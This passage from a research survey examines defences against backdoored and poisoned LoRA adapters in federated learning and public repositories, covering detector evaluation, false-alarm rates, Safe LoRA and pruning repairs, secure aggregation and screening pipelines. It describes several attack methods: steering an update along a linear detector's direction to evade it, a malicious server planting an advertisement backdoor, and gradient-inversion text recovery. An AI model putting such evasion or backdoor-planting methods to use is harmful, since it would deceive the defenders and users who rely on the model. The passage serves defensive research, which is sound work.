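Researchers sometimes test a detector by adding random noise to the weights and checking that its decisions don't change. This shows that the detector tolerates accidental changes such as rounding errors, but it provides little evidence that the detector can withstand deliberate attempts to evade it.

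The probe of Tao and colleagues appears to be a linear detector that takes 40,960 numbers as input. A change to those numbers affects the score of such a detector only through the change's component along the detector's direction. A random change is spread over all 40,960 dimensions, so that component is typically about 1/√40,960 of its total length, or 0.5%. Someone who deliberately aligned a change of the same length with the detector's direction could move the score about 200 times as far.

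Repeating the noise test doesn't help much. Even the most effective of a million random changes would probably move the score only 2–3% as far as a deliberately chosen change of the same length. A convincing test needs an attacker who knows how the detector works and has time to adapt to it. It also has to check that the updates that escape detection still produce the malicious behaviour.

### When one update holds too little information

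Better inspection can fix failures where the uploads contained evidence of malicious training. Checking the product of the LoRA factors catches what checking each factor separately misses, exact averaging eliminates the cross terms, and inspecting early rounds may help detect backdoors whose signal later fades. Inspection cannot reliably separate poisoned updates from honest ones when they overlap on everything the defender can measure.

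Suppose a statistic is normally distributed with the same spread for clean and poisoned updates, and poisoning raises its average by d standard deviations. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Shift d | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.26 | 0.57 |

Lelle measured the first and last shifts for the variation in update size, on the 1.5B and 7B models respectively. The measured AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.645, close to these values given that each comparison had only four clean adapters. With a shift of 0.26, collecting more clean adapters would help a defender estimate the overlap more accurately, but wouldn't reduce it.

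Reducing the overlap requires a better measurement or less background variation. On the 7B model, changing the random seed moved the statistic by up to 6.4 millionths at a fixed amount of poison, while changing the amount of poison within one seed moved it by at most 2.7 millionths. Lelle therefore suggests features that correct for the starting matrices, but hasn't tested them. A federated server could do this more easily than a downloader because it supplies those matrices. The weights may also contain evidence of poisoning that this statistic doesn't capture, since PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT did much better on other 7B models.

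A server can also combine evidence from several rounds. If a client uploads 30 times and the random variation is independent each time, averaging its scores increases d by a factor of √30. This would raise d from 0.26 to 1.42 and the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.84. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a client trains on the same data every time. For example, a hospital with unusual patients sends unusual updates in every round, and averaging them doesn't make them look more normal.

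When poison is dispersed across clients, the backdoor may be easier to detect in the global update than in the clients' own updates, because the averaging that teaches the model the backdoor also strengthens its signal relative to the differences between clients. A server could run a detector for finished adapters on the global adapter, although training the detector would require labelled examples from similar federations. Zhao and colleagues didn't try this. If it worked, the server would learn that the model had a backdoor but not which clients had contributed to it. Even if a detector could identify those clients, they would be people who had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, and their parameters wouldn't show who had planted it.

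## What can a defender do with an imperfect signal?

A detector that raises false alarms can still be useful if the defender treats each alarm as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. How closely they can look depends mainly on how many updates they have to screen. They also have to weigh detection against the clients' privacy.

### How many alarms are false?

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detector on 50 clean adapters for each base model, and it flagged none of them. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of flagging none of 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the true rate for each base model could therefore be as high as about 5.8%.

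If one adapter in 1,000 is malicious and the detector catches it, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5.8% would also flag about 58 clean adapters, so only one alarm in 59 would be real. Pooling the results for the three base models gives 150 clean adapters without a false alarm, which lowers the upper limit on the rate to 2%, or about 20 false alarms per 1,000 adapters. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a defender would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm.

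These limits apply only to adapters like the ones in the test, which came from four English datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, GSM8K and SQuAD-v2. Suppose 2% of a repository's clean adapters are for rare languages, and a detector flags all of those and no others. Its false-alarm rate is 2% overall but 100% for people who publish rare-language adapters. If the test set had no rare-language adapters, the measured rate would be zero.

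### Ten clients or 100,000 adapters

If each client in a ten-client federation also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, an alarm is just as likely to be false as in a repository, but the federation gets far fewer alarms. Screening ten honest clients once produces 0.58 false alarms on average, and the organisers can phone a flagged client to ask about its data. A repository with 100,000 adapters gets about 5,800 false alarms, many on adapters from publishers it can't identify. Lelle puts the number of adapters on public sites in the hundreds of thousands.

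How often an alarm is correct also depends on the share of attackers. Several of the federated experiments had three malicious clients out of ten. With that share, a detector that catches every attacker and has a false-alarm rate of 5.8% is right about 88% of the time when it raises an alarm. If only one client in 1,000 were malicious, the same detector's alarms would be right less than 2% of the time. A server operator who copies a rule from those experiments may therefore punish far more honest clients than the published results suggest.

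If the server screens in every round, it will probably keep flagging the same one or two honest clients by mistake. This makes the false alarms easier to investigate, but an automatic penalty would punish those clients repeatedly.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose one of ten clients training a film assistant supplies all of the Portuguese conversations, and a detector wrongly flags it.

Rejecting the update means that the model learns no Portuguese. This is the most effective response if the alarm is right, but it wastes more useful training than any other response if the alarm is wrong.

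Reducing the client's weight is a compromise. The lowest weight in the client-level version of Tao and colleagues' method is 0.13. If all ten clients have equal amounts of data, this weight cuts the Portuguese client's share of the average from 10% to 1.4%, so the model would probably learn Portuguese very slowly. A real attacker with the same weight would also keep a 1.4% share and could use it to influence the model in every round.

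Quarantine means holding the update back while someone tests how the model behaves with it. This delays an honest publisher's update. In a federation, the update also becomes outdated as the global model changes, but missing one round out of 100 matters little. Behavioural tests can miss backdoors with unfamiliar triggers, and a tester who only knows English may struggle to clear a Portuguese adapter.

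A defender can repair the updates or the finished model instead of excluding participants. The defender can apply repair to every update without deciding who is malicious, so the main question is how much it damages honest participants' contributions. Ye and colleagues repaired a federated model by training it further on safe examples. Other methods edit the LoRA matrices directly.

### Safe LoRA

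Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a repair that needs no training data. It relies on publishers releasing two versions of a model: a base version, and a chat version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each weight matrix, the method works like this:

1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights: V = W_chat − W_base.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Multiplying an update by C keeps mostly the output directions that chat training changed a lot.
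3. Compute the cosine similarity between the update ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave it alone.

Since CBA = (CB)A, the repair only changes B, and the adapter keeps its rank.

Suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, and chat training changed only the first output's weight, by 0.5. Then C halves the first entry of an update and sets the second to zero. An update of (3, 1) becomes (1.5, 0), which has a similarity of 0.95 to the original. This is above a threshold of τ = 0.35, so the method keeps the original. An update of (1, 3) becomes (0.5, 0), with a similarity of 0.32, so the method replaces the original with (0.5, 0).

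The similarity doesn't measure harm. It is the same for ΔW and −ΔW, so it can't distinguish an update that reinforces chat training from one that undoes it. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to get around it.

C is also only a fast approximation of the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is a square invertible matrix, the exact projection is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues still found that the exact version worked nearly as well as C, so their matrices may not have been invertible, or rounding errors may have contributed.

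In the main test, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat to summarise conversations, using 1,000 ordinary examples, with or without 100 harmful ones added. Summary quality is the overlap with reference summaries, and harmfulness is GPT-4's rating from 1 (safest) to 5. The last column shows how often the model answered a harmful request without a refusal phrase.

| Training | Repair | Summary quality | Harmfulness | Harmful requests answered |
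|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 34.0% | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| Ordinary | None | 49.6% | 1.27 | 9.7% |
| Ordinary | Safe LoRA | 51.0% | 1.06 | 3.9% |
| With harmful examples | None | 50.7% | 2.63 | 45.5% |
| With harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 1.30 | 8.8% |

With this threshold, the repair replaced about 11% of the LoRA updates and removed most of the harm without measurably degrading the honest adapter. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it had to replace about 35%, and the honest adapter's summary quality fell from 49.0% to 47.6%.

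Another test used only the harmful examples and replaced every update. The repaired Llama 2 model then scored almost the same as the original chat model on safety and general helpfulness. This would be expected if the repair had erased most of the adapter, which is fine when the adapter is purely harmful but would remove useful training from an honest one.

Repair can also help people who have done nothing wrong. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 3% to 87%. Safe LoRA reduced that share to 7%.

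### Newer tests of the same idea

Ao, Dong and colleagues, in *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025), delete the suspicious parts of an adapter instead of replacing them. They apply the exact projection P to each layer's update and measure the distance d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖. They then compute a score:

score = [(s_max − s_min)/IQR] × (d − average d)

Here s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest distances within the adapter, after a correction for outliers, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of the distances. These values are the same for every layer of an adapter, so the ten layers with the largest distances get the ten highest scores. Ao and colleagues delete those ten layers. This rule always deletes ten layers, even from honest adapters, and can't be used to determine whether an adapter is malicious.

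They compared both repairs on adapters trained on conversation summaries and 100 harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered.

| Model | Before training | No repair | Safe LoRA | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.2% | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.6% | 23.5% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
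| Gemma 7B | 9.3% | 70.5% | 33.6% | 25.6% |

Both methods worked fairly well on the Llama models, with little or no loss of summary quality. On Gemma, a quarter of harmful requests still succeeded after pruning. With Llama 2 adapters trained only on Alpaca, pruning cut the share of harmful requests answered from 25% to 5% and left the quality of the answers about the same. The pruned model's reported harmfulness score of 0.79 can't be right, because the scale starts at 1.

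*SafeMERGE* (2025) applied Safe LoRA to Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, tuning the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. It found that the choice of reference model can also matter. A repository would therefore need to set up the repair separately for each base model, as it would for a detector.

These experiments measured refusals and used mainstream tasks, so they provide little evidence about how repair affects a Portuguese or specialist adapter, which may depend on directions that chat training hardly changed. A backdoor that recommends soup might survive repair because it has no obvious connection with refusals.

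### Detection needs what privacy hides

Rejection, weighting and quarantine all require the server to single out one client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this, and it has become practical for LoRA. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) used CKKS, an encryption scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The server added up encrypted adapters without reading any of them individually, with no loss of accuracy and little extra computation. A server using this scheme could still repair the resulting global adapter, but it couldn't use the probe of Tao and colleagues to score individual clients' adapters.

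Clients have good reason to hide their updates. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) studies a malicious server that tampers with the base model and the LoRA matrices before sending them out, so that the clients' gradients expose their text. With adapters of rank 4, the server recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly for three of the four models tested. It recovered at least 98% of the tokens when a client trained on eight texts at once, and 42–52% with 64 texts.

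A low rank limits how much text each layer exposes, but the server can combine layers. Several layers at rank 2 revealed as much as one layer at rank 16. However, Sami and colleagues did not try to keep the tampered model useful, so a client who tested it before training might notice. Their main text experiments also used BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than the language models in most of the detection studies.

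Hiding individual updates doesn't guarantee privacy either. *SOMP* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing several texts from an aggregated gradient, though not specifically for LoRA. Adding random noise to the updates can reduce leakage, but *FedShield-LLM* (2025) notes that accuracy drops when the privacy guarantee is strong.

Some compromises might allow detection without full access. In *SHE-LoRA* (2025), clients encrypt only the parameters most likely to leak data. A server could inspect the rest, but the encrypted parameters may well be the most useful for detection.

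The server could also run a linear probe on the encrypted update, though apparently no one has tested this. It would need only the update's weighted sum v·x and its squared length, which the clients could jointly decrypt while leaving the rest encrypted. Because the server would score the same encrypted update that it averages, an attacker couldn't submit a harmless one for inspection and a different one for training.

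Trusted hardware could also work in principle. A protected part of the server's processor would score each update and release only the scores and the average, but the clients would have to trust the hardware and the program running on it.

### When the server is the attacker

Detection by the server assumes that the server is honest. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) showed how a server could plant a backdoor without seeing any client's data. The server infers from the uploads what the clients' data are about, generates similar examples that contain an advertisement, and trains the final model on them just before distributing it. A medical assistant might then recommend a particular clinic whenever a patient asks for one.

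The backdoor worked in most cases, and ordinary answers stayed about as good as before. The effect of rank depended on the model:

| Model and data | Rank 1024 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 93% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mental health | 93% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B, medical | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B, mental health | 92% | 95% |

A lower rank therefore isn't a dependable defence. The results also may not apply to a typical LoRA federation, because Zhu and colleagues focused on ranks far higher than the 4 to 32 that most federated experiments use. They did so because adapters of rank 256 or less trained poorly in their setup.

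The attack still worked 98–100% of the time under secure aggregation, where the server receives only combined updates. Adding random noise didn't stop it either, and even light noise roughly halved the quality ratings of the model's ordinary answers.

Clients have to check the server's work themselves. In two tests with full fine-tuning, the malicious last step changed the model 2.4 and 2.9 times as much as an average round. Clients who kept earlier versions could notice this, unless the server deliberately kept the change small. They could also train the final model on their own data before using it. After 20 steps of five examples each, the backdoor still worked 80% of the time, but after 100 steps only 8%.

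Zhu and colleagues' backdoor faded with clean training, a much better result for the defender than Luong and Chen's, in which backdoors often survived. They suggest that it faded because its trigger was an ordinary request, which the clients' data can gradually teach the model to answer normally, whereas a rare trigger word may never appear in clean data.

Cryptographic protocols can also verify that the server combined the updates correctly. Zhu and colleagues consider the overhead high for models with billions of parameters, but it should be lower for LoRA, where the server combines only a few million numbers.

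### A screening sequence for a federation

Suppose ten film clubs train an assistant together, and only one has Portuguese data. They let the server see individual updates.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Clients compare the base model's hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with the publisher's | The server hasn't altered the base model | Whether the publisher's model is safe |
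| The server scores each client's change to BA and compares the clients | An update resembles known attacks or differs from the others | Whether the reason is malice or unusual data |
| The server holds back a flagged update and tests the model with and without it | Whether the update weakens refusals on the test requests | Whether it contains a backdoor with an unknown trigger |
| The organisers ask the club about its data | Whether there is a plausible innocent explanation | Whether the explanation is true, unless they can see examples |
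| The server repairs the final adapter and tests it again | Whether the model refuses the test requests | Whether a backdoor remains, or who caused any damage |
| Clients compare the final model with earlier rounds | Whether the last change was unusually large | Whether the server made a small malicious change |

If all ten clubs are honest and the false-alarm rate is 5.8%, the second stage has a 45% chance of flagging at least one of them. The organisers should therefore expect to have this conversation, and it may well be with the Portuguese club. Holding back that club's update for one round does little damage, but automatically rejecting it every round would remove Portuguese from the assistant.

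If the clubs insist on secure aggregation, the server can't score or hold back individual updates. It can still repair and test the final adapter, and the clients can check the server.

### A screening sequence for a repository

A repository can't phone thousands of publishers, so it needs cheap tests first and expensive ones later. Suppose it holds 100,000 adapters, 100 of them backdoored:

1. The repository reads each adapter's settings file and chooses a detector for that base model, rank and training method. If it has none, the adapter goes straight to behavioural testing.
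2. The detector scores the weights. Suppose every adapter has a suitable detector, which catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5.8% of honest adapters.
3. The repository quarantines the flagged adapters and tests them on their advertised tasks, harmful requests and many possible triggers. Suppose this catches 60% of the remaining backdoors and wrongly fails 1% of honest adapters.
4. A person examines the adapters that failed both tests and asks the publishers to explain.

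The first three steps divide the adapters into three groups:

| Result | Backdoored | Honest | Share backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged by the detector | 10 | 94,106 | 0.01% |
| Flagged, but passed the behavioural tests | 36 | 5,736 | 0.6% |
| Failed both | 54 | 58 | 48% |

The reviewer has to examine only 112 adapters instead of almost 5,900, and about half of those 112 are real cases. The reviewer can discover that an apparent backdoor is an advertised feature, but can't prove that the publisher of a real backdoor planted it knowingly.

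The adapters in the middle group are about six times as likely to be backdoored as an average upload, even though they passed the behavioural tests. The repository could release them with a warning, so that a hospital could avoid them while a hobbyist might accept the risk. It should also keep every adapter's weights and rescan them when researchers discover new attacks.

These figures assume that the two tests make independent mistakes. An adapter for a rare language could easily fail both, because its weights are unusual and the testers can't judge its answers. The figures also assume a familiar type of attack. If an unfamiliar backdoor reduced the detector's catch rate from 90% to 20%, the unflagged group would contain 80 backdoored adapters instead of 10, and the repository's operators would see no sign of the difference.
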